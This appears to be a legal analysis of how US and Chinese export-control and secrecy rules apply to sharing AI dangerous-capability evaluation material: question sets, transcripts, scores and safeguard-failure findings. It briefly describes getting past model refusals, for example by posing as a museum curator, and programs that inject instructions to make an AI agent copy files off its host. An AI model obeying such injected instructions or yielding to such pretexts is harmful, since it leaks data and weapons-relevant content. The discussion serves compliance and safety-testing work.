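# US and Chinese Export, Research and Secrecy Rules Applied to AI Evaluation Knowledge

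## Evaluation knowledge and the laws that can restrict its sharing

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence model can do or how it behaves. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run them. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause large-scale harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Evaluation knowledge is everything an evaluation uses or produces, and several American and Chinese laws restrict who may receive parts of it. Most of those laws deal with goods, weapons and official documents, and are awkward to apply to AI tests.

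### What a dangerous-capability evaluation produces

Suppose the feared skill were repairing a mechanical watch, and evaluators wanted to know whether a model could guide a complete beginner through the job. They would break the repair into stages: finding the fault, opening the case, choosing a replacement part and reassembling the movement. For each stage they would write questions and practical tasks, give them to the model and have watchmakers grade the answers. A model that does badly at first may do much better with a different prompt, a parts catalogue to search or several attempts. Evaluators therefore also work on elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and techniques that bring out a model's best performance. If the developer has trained the model to refuse questions about watches, the evaluators try to get round the refusal and record what worked.

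Real tests follow the same pattern. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) summarises the biological tests that the AI developer Anthropic has described. Evaluators set multi-step tasks in which the model designs pathogen sequences and drafts matching laboratory protocols. They ask short-answer questions about biological weapons, and they have the model engineer harmless organisms as a proxy for inventing new threats. They also hold long conversations about weapon design to judge whether the model would make an attacker more skilful.

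Such work yields six kinds of material, which the law can treat differently.

| Part | What it contains | In the watch test |
|---|---|---|
| Written method | The plan: what to test, how to grade it, which result would cause alarm | A rule that a beginner must finish all four stages within a day |
| Test software | Code that puts tasks to the model, runs its tools and marks the replies | The program that sends the questions and adds up the marks |
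| Question set | The questions and tasks, usually with reference answers | Two hundred questions on faults and parts, with the watchmakers' answers |
| Transcripts | The full record of prompts and model answers | Every repair instruction the model gave, right or wrong |
| Scores | The numerical results | 71% of the reassembly questions correct |
| Findings about elicitation or safeguard failures | What raised the score, and what defeated the refusals | A note that the refusals stopped when the user posed as a museum curator |

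The parts of evaluation knowledge differ in how much hazardous information they contain. A written method can explain grading without any facts about pathogens, whereas a transcript from a capable model may come close to an instruction manual. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a model trained only on public data can still combine public facts into something that no single source contains, and the combination may count as new controlled information.

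The United States and China compete over AI, but each has reason to care how well the other tests its models. A model that helps a terrorist group build a pathogen threatens both countries, whichever one trained it. Sharing a written evaluation method carries little risk because it reveals almost nothing about any particular model, and it lets officials in both countries read each other's scores on the same scale. Sharing a warning about a safeguard failure can also be worthwhile if the same technique works on models in both countries.

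There are equally concrete reasons to withhold evaluation knowledge. A held-out question set consists of test questions that evaluators keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. A rival developer that has the questions can train for a high score or, in a test of dangerous skills, a reassuringly low one. Transcripts may contain the dangerous information itself. Elicitation techniques make a model more capable, so sharing them gives the recipient a stronger model as well as a better test. An attacker can use a safeguard failure until the developer repairs it, and a competitor can tell from scores how far ahead or behind it is. Questions and transcripts are what one government would most need to check the other's claims, but they are also what each has most reason to withhold.

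### How information becomes an export

Export control laws require government permission before certain goods, software or information go abroad or reach foreigners. The main American rules for civilian items with possible military uses are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. Under *Part 734*, which sets the EAR's scope, an export includes any transmission out of the United States "in any manner", such as an email to Shanghai or an upload to a server there. A person can also release information by speaking or writing to a foreigner, or by letting a foreigner see something that reveals it, so sharing a screen on a video call may be enough. The same release inside an American office is a "deemed export" to the foreign colleague's country.

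Someone who hands over a password knowing that it will release controlled information without authorisation needs the same permission as for the information itself. BIS does not treat sending or storing unclassified files as an export if end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard protects them and nobody deliberately stores them in a country on its arms-embargo list, which includes China. This helps with backups and data in transit, but does little for a person who wants a colleague in Beijing to read the file, because reading it is a release.

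The EAR apply to "technology" and to software. *Technology Definitions*, a page from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, reproduces their definition of technology as information "necessary for" the development, production, use or upkeep of an item, in tangible or intangible form. Information outside that definition is not subject to the EAR, with a minor exception for boycott rules. A transcript with a working synthesis route could easily be described as necessary for producing something, while a bare percentage score would be hard to describe that way.

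Only some transfers of items subject to the EAR need a licence. A licence is the agency's permission for a described transfer to a specified recipient, while a licence exception is a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. Whether a transfer needs either depends first on the Commerce Control List, whose numbered entries describe controlled items and the reasons for controlling them. Items subject to the EAR that match no entry are labelled EAR99. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a guide for its researchers, warns that although many EAR99 exports need no licence, the destination, recipient or intended use can still trigger a licence requirement or a ban.

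The time licensing takes matters as much as the outcome. Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that initial licensing takes a month or more, while competition pushes AI companies to finish evaluations in weeks. However, BIS can grant multi-year authorisations for repeated transfers to specified foreign parties. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that certain biological technology can go without a licence to members of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate controls against chemical and biological weapons. BIS's *Part 772* does not list China as a member, so this relief can cover a British or Canadian colleague but not a Chinese one.

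### The stricter regime for military subjects

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items and related technical data, as set out in the US Munitions List. The State Department administers them through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. Unlike the EAR, the ITAR require approval by default. Under the Department of State's *22 CFR Part 120*, an exporter must obtain the Directorate's approval before exporting any defence article, including technical data, unless an exemption applies. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines technical data as information required for purposes such as the design, production, operation or testing of a defence article. The definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, and information in the public domain.

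One biological evaluation can fall under both the EAR and the ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues give the examples of prompts that elicit a synthesis protocol for the toxin ricin, which potentially fall under the EAR, and a testing protocol that reveals how to weaponise anthrax spores, which potentially falls under the ITAR. Good intentions do not change the classification, because the Department of State specifies that the intended use of an article after export, civilian or military, is not by itself a factor. The ITAR covers help as well as documents. Its definition of export, in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.50*, includes performing a defence service for a foreign person, and Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* gives the example of training a foreign national to design a defence article.

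Sharing ITAR-controlled content with China is practically ruled out. Berkeley Lab describes a general policy of refusing licences for countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Anyone unsure which regime applies can ask the Directorate for a "commodity jurisdiction" determination. The Directorate must give a preliminary response within 10 working days, and if it has not given a final answer after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster handling.

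Other agencies have narrower responsibilities. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control nuclear exports, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions. The EAR also cover conduct. Without authorisation, Americans may not knowingly support the development of biological weapons anywhere in the world. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that eliciting weapons advice from a model in order to test it should not count as support, but they wrote in December 2025 that BIS had not yet issued explicit guidance.

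### Penalties, including for innocent mistakes

BIS's *Penalties* gives the criminal maximum under the EAR as 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also bar a violator from transactions subject to the EAR. The ITAR criminal maximum is also $1 million and 20 years per violation, according to East Carolina University's *Penalties Overview*. The main ITAR civil maximum is $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025). These 2025 amounts still apply because a government shutdown left the United States without the October 2025 price data for the yearly adjustment, and Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for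 2026*, told agencies to keep the old figures. For researchers who exchange files without payment, the fixed sum is probably the civil maximum, since there is no transaction value to double. However, it applies to each violation, and several emails may count as several violations.

Criminal punishment under the EAR's parent statute requires wilfulness, but civil liability often requires no fault. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the airline had unwittingly sent three American signal generators from Germany to Iran without a licence. The D.C. Circuit upheld Commerce's view that a civil penalty needs no proof of knowledge, but sent the $100,000 fine back for a reasoned decision on the amount.

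The same court, the D.C. Circuit, extended strict liability to those who aid a violation in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022). BIS had accused FedEx of aiding 53 unlicensed exports, alleging that its screening software flagged a recipient only when the name matched the government's list exactly. FedEx settled for $500,000, then sued over the legal standard and lost. The judges looked only for extreme error because Congress had closed the ordinary route of review, but they also found support for strict liability in the statute's text. The 1993 decision relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a litigant might try to reopen the question, but that possibility is too uncertain for anyone planning an exchange to rely on.

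Enforcement has grown, too. BIS reported about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. One $95 million case concerned Cadence Design Systems' exports of chip-design software and hardware to parties on the Entity List, the US government's list of organisations that need a licence to receive specified items.

### The Chinese side

China has two export regimes, and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has a leading role in both. The Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export covers civilian technologies that the government wants to keep or to approve case by case. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers dual-use and military items and related technical data. Separate statutes protect state secrets, "work secrets" (official information below that level) and data classed as "important" or "core" under the Data Security Law. A Chinese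 evaluator's transcript may therefore raise no issue under the export catalogue but still be barred from leaving the country. BIS states in Part 734 that complying with either the EAR or foreign law does not excuse anyone from complying with the other.

### Why good testing practice and the US exclusions conflict

The two most useful exclusions from the EAR both depend on openness. They cover published information and the results of fundamental research, which is research whose results are ordinarily published and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. BIS says that once a researcher or company decides to restrict such results, the results become subject to the EAR if they otherwise fall within its scope. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that signing a confidentiality agreement related to the research, or letting a sponsor decide which results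 they may publish, can have that effect.

Evaluators have good reasons to do these things, because a published question set soon stops being a useful measure and a published safeguard failure invites misuse. An evaluator may therefore need a licence to share dangerous findings with a few trusted colleagues, but might not have needed one to post them on the internet. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that confidential test results generally would not qualify for the exclusions, and they report that OpenAI has complained to the White House that export controls obstruct safety testing. Their article shows that the legal risk is real, but it gives no example of an evaluation that a licence requirement stopped, and its cases come from biology, where the control lists are unusually detailed. Losing the exclusion may change little for a closed arithmetic test, for example, because the material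 will often be EAR99 and need no licence for most recipients.

### The order of questions

Someone who wants to share evaluation knowledge can work through the law in this order, taking each of the six parts separately.

1. **What is it about?** The subject decides which agency has authority and whether a control list entry applies. A question set on anthrax and one on watch repair part company here.
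2. **Is it already public?** If anyone can obtain the material and pass it on freely, the EAR generally do not apply to it.
3. **Did it come from fundamental research?** Unpublished results can qualify if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so.
4. **Who will receive it, and where?** The answer covers the recipient's nationality, employer and intended use. Even EAR99 material can need a licence for some recipients.
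5. **Has the government issued a special order?** BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a named item or transaction that the general rules leave free.
6. **What does the other side's law require?** An American sender needs to know whether the Chinese partner may lawfully send anything back, and under whose approval.

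## Deciding which evaluation content is on a US control list

No entry on the Commerce Control List covers AI evaluations as such. BIS sorts the list by subject into ten categories, including one for computers and one for materials, chemicals, microorganisms and toxins. Each category has five groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. An entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies its category and group. In 1E001, the 1 stands for the category that includes toxins and the E for technology. If evaluators give one model a biology test and a hacking test, the two transcripts belong under different parts of the list. A transcript about tax law probably matches no entry.

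### What makes information "controlled technology"

Information counts as technology under the EAR only if it is necessary for an item's development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing, or for another activity named in a control list entry. BIS includes information in conversations, drawings, formulae and tables, and what a visitor learns by looking. "Production" covers stages from product engineering to testing and quality assurance. "Use" means operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul "and" refurbishing. The "and" suggests that operating instructions alone do not count as "use" technology, though an entry can cover them by naming operation separately.

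Information that meets this definition is on the list only if it relates closely enough to a listed item. Under the *General Technology Note*, a regulation which the University of Washington reproduces, the list controls technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items. "Required" covers only the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance level, characteristic or function.

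BIS explains "required" technology with an imaginary product that is on the list if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. Production methods A, B and C can reach at most 399 MHz, but adding methods D and E gets the product to 400. Only D and E are "required", so an engineer could describe A, B and C to a foreign customer without disclosing anything that this entry controls.

The biological entries name organisms and toxins without setting performance levels such as speed or size, so it is harder to tell which technology they control. Where an entry gives no performance level, BIS reads the listed characteristics in their ordinary dictionary sense. BIS gives the example of an entry for aircraft designed "for military use", which covers any technology peculiar to making such an aircraft, however minor. By analogy, a growth step specific to one listed virus would be controlled even if it were trivial,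 but the sterile technique that every microbiology student learns would not. A step can be controlled even if it also works on something harmless, because BIS accepts that different products can share required technology.

### The six parts of an evaluation under this test

A written evaluation method normally falls outside the list because it explains how to measure a model, not how to make anything. A detailed marking guide is a doubtful case. If it divides the production of a listed toxin into steps and states what a correct answer must include at each step, it may contain more production technology than the answers it is used to grade.

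An evaluator has to check test software separately, against the entries in the software group. A program that sends questions to a model and adds up marks matches none of them, but the tools attached to it may. BIS's *Part 742*, which sets out licence requirements by reason for control, refers to an entry (2D352) for software that is designed for certain DNA synthesis machines and can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. An evaluation that lets a model operate such a machine could include listed software, even if the rest of its code matches no entry.

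The reference answers in a question set usually matter more than the questions in deciding whether the set is controlled. A question such as "Which of these four steps is wrong?" reveals little without the correct answer and the reason for it.

Transcripts are the part of an evaluation most likely to contain controlled technology, but whether they do may depend on their accuracy. A transcript full of errors is arguably not technology, because wrong instructions are not necessary for producing anything. That argument is weaker once experts have marked the transcript, because their corrections may supply the correct instructions and make the marked version more sensitive than the raw one. Even without corrections, a poor transcript may be controlled, because an answer that fails overall can still get the controlled step right.

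Scores rarely raise a problem, since a percentage helps nobody to produce a listed item.

Findings about elicitation and safeguard failures are mostly information about operating an AI model, and since November 2026 the list has had no entry for AI models. A note that performance rose after ten attempts, or that refusals stopped when the user claimed to be a museum curator, therefore seems to match no entry on the list. But evaluators often illustrate such notes with the answer the technique produced. That answer needs the same check as any other transcript, so it helps to separate it from the note before classifying either.

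### The entries for biology and chemistry

The table lists the entries most likely to apply to dangerous-capability evaluations. The licence rules come from BIS's Part 742, except those in the last row, which come from a law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*. Every entry requires a licence for China unless an exception applies.

| Subject | Listed items | Technology entries | Main reason for control | Licence needed for |
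|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ricin and saxitoxin | 1C351.d.15 and .d.16 | 1E001, 1E351 | Chemical and biological weapons, Column 1 | All destinations |
| Other listed pathogens and toxins | Rest of 1C351; 1C353; 1C354 | 1E001, 1E351 | Chemical and biological weapons, Column 2 | All destinations outside the Australia Group |
| Precursors of chemical weapons | 1C350 | 1E001, 1E350, 1E351 | Chemical and biological weapons, Column 2 | All destinations outside the Australia Group |
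| Civilian items useful for nuclear explosives | Entries marked NP 1 or NP 2 | Entries marked NP 1 or NP 2 | Nuclear non-proliferation | China under both marks; other countries vary |
| Tools that create, control or deliver intrusion software | 4A005, 4D004 | 4E001.a, 4E001.c | National security, Column 1 | All destinations except Canada |

Entries 1C351 (human and animal pathogens and toxins), 1C353 (genetic elements and genetically modified organisms) and 1C354 (plant pathogens) cover physical materials. The relevant entries for a transcript are 1E001 and 1E351. Part 742 describes the biological technology in these two entries as technology for "production and/or disposal", which seems to exclude an account of how a disease spreads or how doctors treat it.

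The relief for Australia Group members does not cover ricin and saxitoxin. Until December 2023, almost all of these biological entries required a licence even for close allies. BIS's *Allied Governments Favorable Treatment* (2023) explains that BIS dropped the requirement for most of them after finding that in 2021 it had approved about 1,000 applications to send such items to Australia Group members and refused none. BIS kept the worldwide requirement for the two toxins because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An American evaluator may therefore be able to show a British colleague a transcript about producing Nipah virus without this kind of licence, but would need one for a comparable transcript about ricin.

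Older guides give the wrong paragraph numbers for these toxins. BIS's *Implementation of Certain Australia Group Decisions* (2024) added another toxin to the list and moved ricin from .d.14 to .d.15 and saxitoxin from .d.15 to .d.16. Anyone using a compliance file with the old numbers would apply the worldwide rule to the wrong pair of toxins.

BIS reviews applications to send such technology to China case by case and refuses them if the export would make a "material contribution" to chemical or biological weapons. The factors include the stated purpose, the risk of diversion, any earlier refusals involving the parties, and whether the recipient can store the material securely. Applications for China must also pass a separate policy in BIS's national security rules. For Russia and Belarus, BIS's general policy is to deny applications.

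For chemistry, 1C350 lists precursor and intermediate chemicals used to make chemical warfare agents. The related technology includes how to produce or dispose of those precursors. It also includes help with plants designed to make them: overall design, equipment selection, construction supervision, staff training, and "consultation on specific problems". The last item closely describes the long conversations that evaluators deliberately hold with a model to have it troubleshoot a production line.

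Evaluators can make classification easier by testing a model's laboratory skills on a harmless organism that no control-list entry names. The resulting protocol is not production technology for a listed organism just because it tests similar skills. However, a step that is peculiarly responsible for making the listed organism remains controlled even when it appears in a protocol for a harmless relative.

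### Nuclear subjects and the Energy Department's rules

Nuclear evaluations involve more than one agency. Under the EAR, BIS marks civilian items that could matter for nuclear explosives as NP 1 or NP 2. An NP 1 item needs a licence for every country except those on a list of Nuclear Suppliers Group members, which omits China even though China belongs to the group. The licence requirement for NP 2 items names China. BIS's general policy towards China is extended review or denial for items that would make a "direct and significant contribution" to nuclear weapons or their delivery systems.

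The Energy Department regulates most technology for the nuclear fuel cycle itself. Its rules, in Part 810 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover unclassified technology and assistance for activities such as operating reactors, enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. A general authorisation lets Americans give some kinds of help to listed countries, but China is not listed, so helping a Chinese recipient requires specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy. Because the rules cover assistance, an expert who corrects a model's answers about enrichment for a Chinese partner could need authorisation. Part 810 does not apply to public information or the results of fundamental research.

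The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 separately classifies data on nuclear weapon design as Restricted Data unless the government has declassified them. If an evaluator suspects that a transcript contains such data, an export licence would not solve the problem, because the data may be classified.

### Intrusion software and the reporting of vulnerabilities

The hacking entries depend on the term "intrusion software". According to *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, the core of the EAR definition is software that someone has made or adapted specifically to escape monitoring tools or to get past a computer's "protective countermeasures". The software must also extract or alter data, or make a program run external instructions.

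The list controls the systems and software that generate, command or deliver intrusion software (4A005 and 4D004), the technology for those tools (4E001.a) and the technology for developing intrusion software (4E001.c), but not intrusion software itself. Akin Gump reports that BIS applies this exclusion even when the intrusion software is also designed to generate or deliver other intrusion software. If a model under test writes a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, the exploit code may match none of these entries, but the model's explanation of how to develop such an exploit may be 4E001.c technology that needs a licence for China.

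A note to 4E001 contains the main exemption. As Akin Gump's *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* shows, it excludes "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from both 4E001.a and 4E001.c. Technology sent for either purpose is EAR99. In 2017, after the security industry objected to an earlier version of the controls, the United States negotiated the exemption into the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral agreement on arms and dual-use exports.

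How much the exemption for vulnerability disclosure helps evaluators depends on the recipient's role. The EAR define "vulnerability disclosure" as identifying or reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing the flaw with them. If an American evaluator's model finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router, a report to the company's security team fits this definition well. A Beijing research group that wants the same report to test whether Chinese models can find the flaw is not responsible for fixing the router, so the exemption is much less likely to apply.

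The note covers only technology. For software under 4D004, an evaluator has to use the licence exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). BIS's *Cybersecurity Items EAR FAQs* (2022) address the use of ACE for private recipients in countries such as China as a separate question. They also cover penetration-testing software, which security staff use to attack their own systems, under both 4D004 and the encryption entry 5D002. Evaluators who give a model a set of such tools should therefore check each tool separately.

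A prompt that defeats a model's refusals does not fit these entries well. It is text and not obviously "software", which the EAR define as a collection of programs, and the refusals are hardly a computer's protective countermeasures in the usual sense. A program that automatically writes malicious instructions to make an AI agent copy files off the machine it runs on fits much better. The definition predates such agents, so an evaluator who wants to send such a program to China would do better to ask BIS for a classification than to rely on the word "software".

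### What EAR99 means for China

Most evaluation material, including arithmetic and coding questions, general test software, scores, and tests of whether a model flatters its users, will match no control-list entry. If it is subject to the EAR, it is EAR99, which the University of Georgia's *Export Control* describes as controlled only for embargoed countries and prohibited end users and end uses.

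China is under a US arms embargo, which matters for the ITAR and several EAR rules, but it is not under a general trade embargo like those on Cuba and Iran. So an exporter can ordinarily send an EAR99 question set to a university in Shanghai without a licence.

EAR99 content cannot go to just anyone in China. BIS restricts even unlisted items for certain nuclear, missile, and chemical and biological weapons uses, and the Entity List includes Chinese AI companies and research institutes. An evaluator who concludes that content is EAR99 therefore still has to check who will receive it and for what purpose. The classification also depends on the file's current contents, so a question set that was EAR99 in March may need another review in June if someone has since added expert answers on toxin production.

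### Where the ITAR takes over

Anyone classifying weapons-related content should check the US Munitions List before the Commerce Control List, because the EAR generally do not control what the ITAR already cover. Florida International University's *ECCN 1C351*, a copy of the Commerce Control List's pathogen entry, directs readers to Category XIV(b) of the Munitions List for modified biological agents and biologically derived substances. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the agents covered by the ITAR as those specifically designed or modified for military purposes. A single transcript can cross from the Commerce Control List to the Munitions List if the conversation moves from producing a natural organism to adapting it as a weapon. An evaluator may then have to split the transcript or treat all of it as ITAR-controlled.

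Besides design and production information, ITAR "technical data" include classified information about defence articles and services, information under an invention secrecy order, and software directly related to defence articles. Berkeley Lab's *Technical Data Technology* lists an exclusion for basic marketing information on function or purpose and for general descriptions of a system. A model's outline of what a guidance system does may well fall under this exclusion, but an answer that works through the design of a particular guidance system may be controlled.

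Whether an answer is controlled does not depend on whether the model is a civilian product. BIS notes that technical data for a component under the ITAR do not move to the EAR merely because the component's developer or manufacturer used civilian equipment. The same reasoning should apply to an answer from a commercial chatbot. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the ITAR exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents.

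### When a model's answer is controlled, and who exports it

So far the analysis has treated a transcript like any other document, an approach that Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* defends at length. Both sets of regulations define controlled information by its function, regardless of whether an engineer wrote it, somebody photocopied it or a model generated it. The exclusion for published information will cover many answers but not all, because models can combine public facts into something new. On this view, an American evaluator who records a Chinese model's answer in the United States must classify it the same way as an answer from an American model.

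The Law Reform Institute, a policy organisation, tested whether publicly available models from four leading US developers would produce information that would probably qualify as technical data under the ITAR. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department which items belong under the regulations. They asked the models plain questions across several categories of the Munitions List, and every model produced such information in at least one category. The testers did not try to get round safeguards, so a determined user would probably have obtained more.

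As Just Security acknowledges, the test was a proof of concept, not a systematic measurement. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were right, and wrong instructions may not count as technical data. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the Institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a route to controlled information. "Probably qualifies" was the judgement of the testers and their expert, not a State Department ruling, and the test did not cover the EAR. It still supports the modest but important conclusion that a conversation with a public model, without any special technique, can leave evaluators with a file they are not allowed to send abroad.

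Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority "to determine and control" the sending of the item. When a user in China asks an American model a question and receives controlled technology, the user is the recipient and cannot also be the exporter. Just Security considers it most defensible to treat the company that developed and deployed the model as the exporter, at least where the same company does both and keeps the weights closed, because that company chose the safeguards and decided who could have an account. Civil liability does not depend on fault, so the company would not automatically be excused if a user evaded its safeguards.

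An evaluation can make someone other than the developer responsible for an export. If an American evaluator saves the model's answer and emails it to Beijing, the evaluator or the evaluator's employer is the exporter, just as an engineer who emailed a drawing would be. Responsibility is less clear if the evaluator lends a Chinese partner a login to a test version of a model that lacks the usual refusals. The developer controls the system, but the evaluator has decided that this person may use it, and the EAR's rule on handing over passwords could apply. The developer and the evaluator should both assume that they could be liable. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, it is hard to identify anyone in the United States who sends the answer, and Just Security leaves that case aside.

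This reading follows closely from the regulations, but it comes largely from one group of lawyers. The Law Reform Institute ran the test, and two of its leaders wrote the biosecurity article by Bloomfield and colleagues with one other person. According to Just Security, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The reading is also hard to apply in practice, which is a reason to doubt that the agencies would enforce it to its limit. Classifying a technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the reader's nationality and location, which a chatbot cannot reliably determine. A developer that blocked every subject on both lists would make its model useless for much ordinary engineering.

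It is easier to check an evaluator's transcripts for controlled content than a chatbot's answers, because the transcripts are finished, the recipients are known, and an expert has time to read doubtful transcripts before anyone sends them. A regulator would have less reason to be lenient with an evaluator who skipped that review. Bloomfield and colleagues add that developers' potential liability for their models' answers is useful because it gives them a reason to find out what the models can produce.

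### The control on model weights, from January 2025 to November 2026

For nearly two years, the Commerce Control List had an entry, 4E091, aimed at AI models themselves. BIS created it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also widened controls on advanced chips. The entry covered the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the entry imposed a worldwide licence requirement and came with its own foreign direct product rule. Such rules extend US controls to some items made abroad with US technology.

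The threshold was 10^26 computational operations in training. BIS excluded models whose weights were already public and closed models less powerful than the best public ones. The entry never covered transcripts or question sets. It would have affected evaluators who wanted to test a copy of a frontier model on their own machines, because sending them the weights would have needed authorisation.

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The announcement did not amend the regulation, so 4E091 stayed in the text for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about which parts of the rule were still valid.

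The uncertainty about 4E091 ended on 19 November 2026, when BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, which BIS said had "never been enforced". Morrison Foerster confirms that the rescission removed 4E091, although BIS kept some other parts of the Diffusion Rule, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The November rule's new requirements concern chips, foreign data centres and chip factories, and BIS did not replace 4E091 with another control on weights. An interim final rule has legal force while the agency collects comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027, and BIS could still revise the rule.

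Guides from 2025 that list 4E091 are therefore out of date. Unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. Because they have no entry of their own, they most likely fall into EAR99, with the limits on recipients and uses described above. BIS can still impose a licence requirement on a particular model by letter, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. The November rule also amended Parts 742, 772 and 774, which hold the licence rules, the definitions and the control list, so anyone classifying material now should work from a text dated after 19 November. Searching the rule for "artificial intelligence" will miss most of the relevant text, because BIS now uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" under an executive order.

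## Using the exclusion for published information

The EAR do not apply to information that is already public, so a published question set can be sent to China without an EAR licence even if it matches a control list entry. This also holds for recipients on the Entity List, whose licence requirements apply only to items subject to the EAR, so an American evaluator may email a posted benchmark to a listed Chinese institute. If the institute then asks how the evaluators got a particular task to work, an answer that goes beyond the posted text is a new release, and the evaluator has to classify it.

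### Which channels count

The rule is section 734.7 of the EAR, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* reproduces as it stood on 13 August 2026. Unclassified technology or software is "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS gives five examples:

1. subscriptions that any individual can buy
2. libraries and other collections open to the public
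3. unlimited distribution at a conference, meeting or exhibition that the interested public can generally attend
4. public dissemination in any other form, including posting on an open website
5. submission of a manuscript, dataset or similar work for publication, under conditions described below.

The words "such as" introduce the list, so a channel that isn't listed can qualify if it meets the general test. An article in an expensive journal still counts as published because anyone may subscribe, but a report that a testing firm sells only to approved customers does not.

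Under official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which applied an earlier version of the rule, a doctoral thesis with limited access was not publicly available. A benchmark on a university server that only staff can open would fail for the same reason. Access forms are harder to judge, but a benchmark is probably still public if the website admits everyone who enters a name, and probably not if the benchmark's creators approve each request.

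Terms of use that forbid sharing the questions are a separate problem, because they restrict further dissemination even when anyone can obtain a copy. Ordinary copyright probably does not count as such a restriction. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), a proposed rule that borrowed the EAR's phrase for the ITAR, explained that the relevant restrictions did not include copyright. A canary string, a marker placed in the file to ask developers to leave the questions out of training data, should not matter either, since readers may still share the file with anyone.

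Two kinds of material stay under the EAR even after someone posts them. One is encryption software in entry 5D002, unless it is publicly available object code whose source code meets separate criteria in section 742.15(b). This affects hacking evaluations because some penetration-testing tools fall under that entry. The other is a file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. If a model under test produces such a file and the evaluators post the transcript, the file stays under the EAR, although the rest of the transcript may leave it.

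The November 2026 chip rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security also amended Part 734, but its summary mentions no change to this exclusion.

### Sending a draft before it is public

Researchers usually need to share work before it is published. Section 734.7 treats a submission as already published if the sender intends the information to become publicly available on acceptance and sends it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, to researchers conducting fundamental research, or to organisers of open conferences and similar gatherings. The co-authors, editors and reviewers may be foreign, so an American evaluator can send a draft benchmark paper, with its dataset, to a co-author in Shanghai.

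The intention to publish has to cover the information actually sent. Suppose two evaluators, one of them American, plan a paper on safeguard failures and agree to leave the working prompts and the model's most detailed answers out of the published version. The American may send the draft under this rule but needs another legal basis for sending the prompts and answers, because nobody intends to publish them. Safety papers often leave out this kind of material, so an evaluator should keep it in a separate file from the start.

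Rejection by a journal does not seem to remove the exclusion for an earlier submission, since the rule depends only on what the sender intended to happen "if accepted". But the material remains unpublished, so a later transfer to someone outside the three groups needs its own justification. Posting the paper openly before emailing it avoids both this problem and any dispute about the sender's intent.

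Section 734.7 does not require government permission to publish. In the 2011 questions and answers, a researcher asked about an Energy Department grant that required clearance before publication. The answer was that this requirement made no difference under the EAR, though violating it might bring penalties under other laws. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who posts a transcript in breach of a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer may have put the transcript outside the EAR but still be liable to the developer.

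### What this means for evaluation material

A method paper on an open preprint server and an open benchmark with its reference answers are not subject to the EAR. Ordinary test software in a public code repository is also excluded, unless the encryption exception applies.

If evaluators publish their method and a hundred sample questions, only those become public, and the held-out question set stays under the EAR. Likewise, any quotations from published papers in a confidential report are outside the regulations, but any unpublished findings are subject to them. A transcript sent to one partner is also unpublished, even if the sender would gladly give it to anyone else who asked. The exclusion matters most for the minority of files that match a list entry.

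Publishing a summary does not make the details behind it public. If a paper reports that a model completed eight of ten stages of a task, this publishes the score but not the transcript showing how the model did so.

### Why a model's answer is not published just because its training data were

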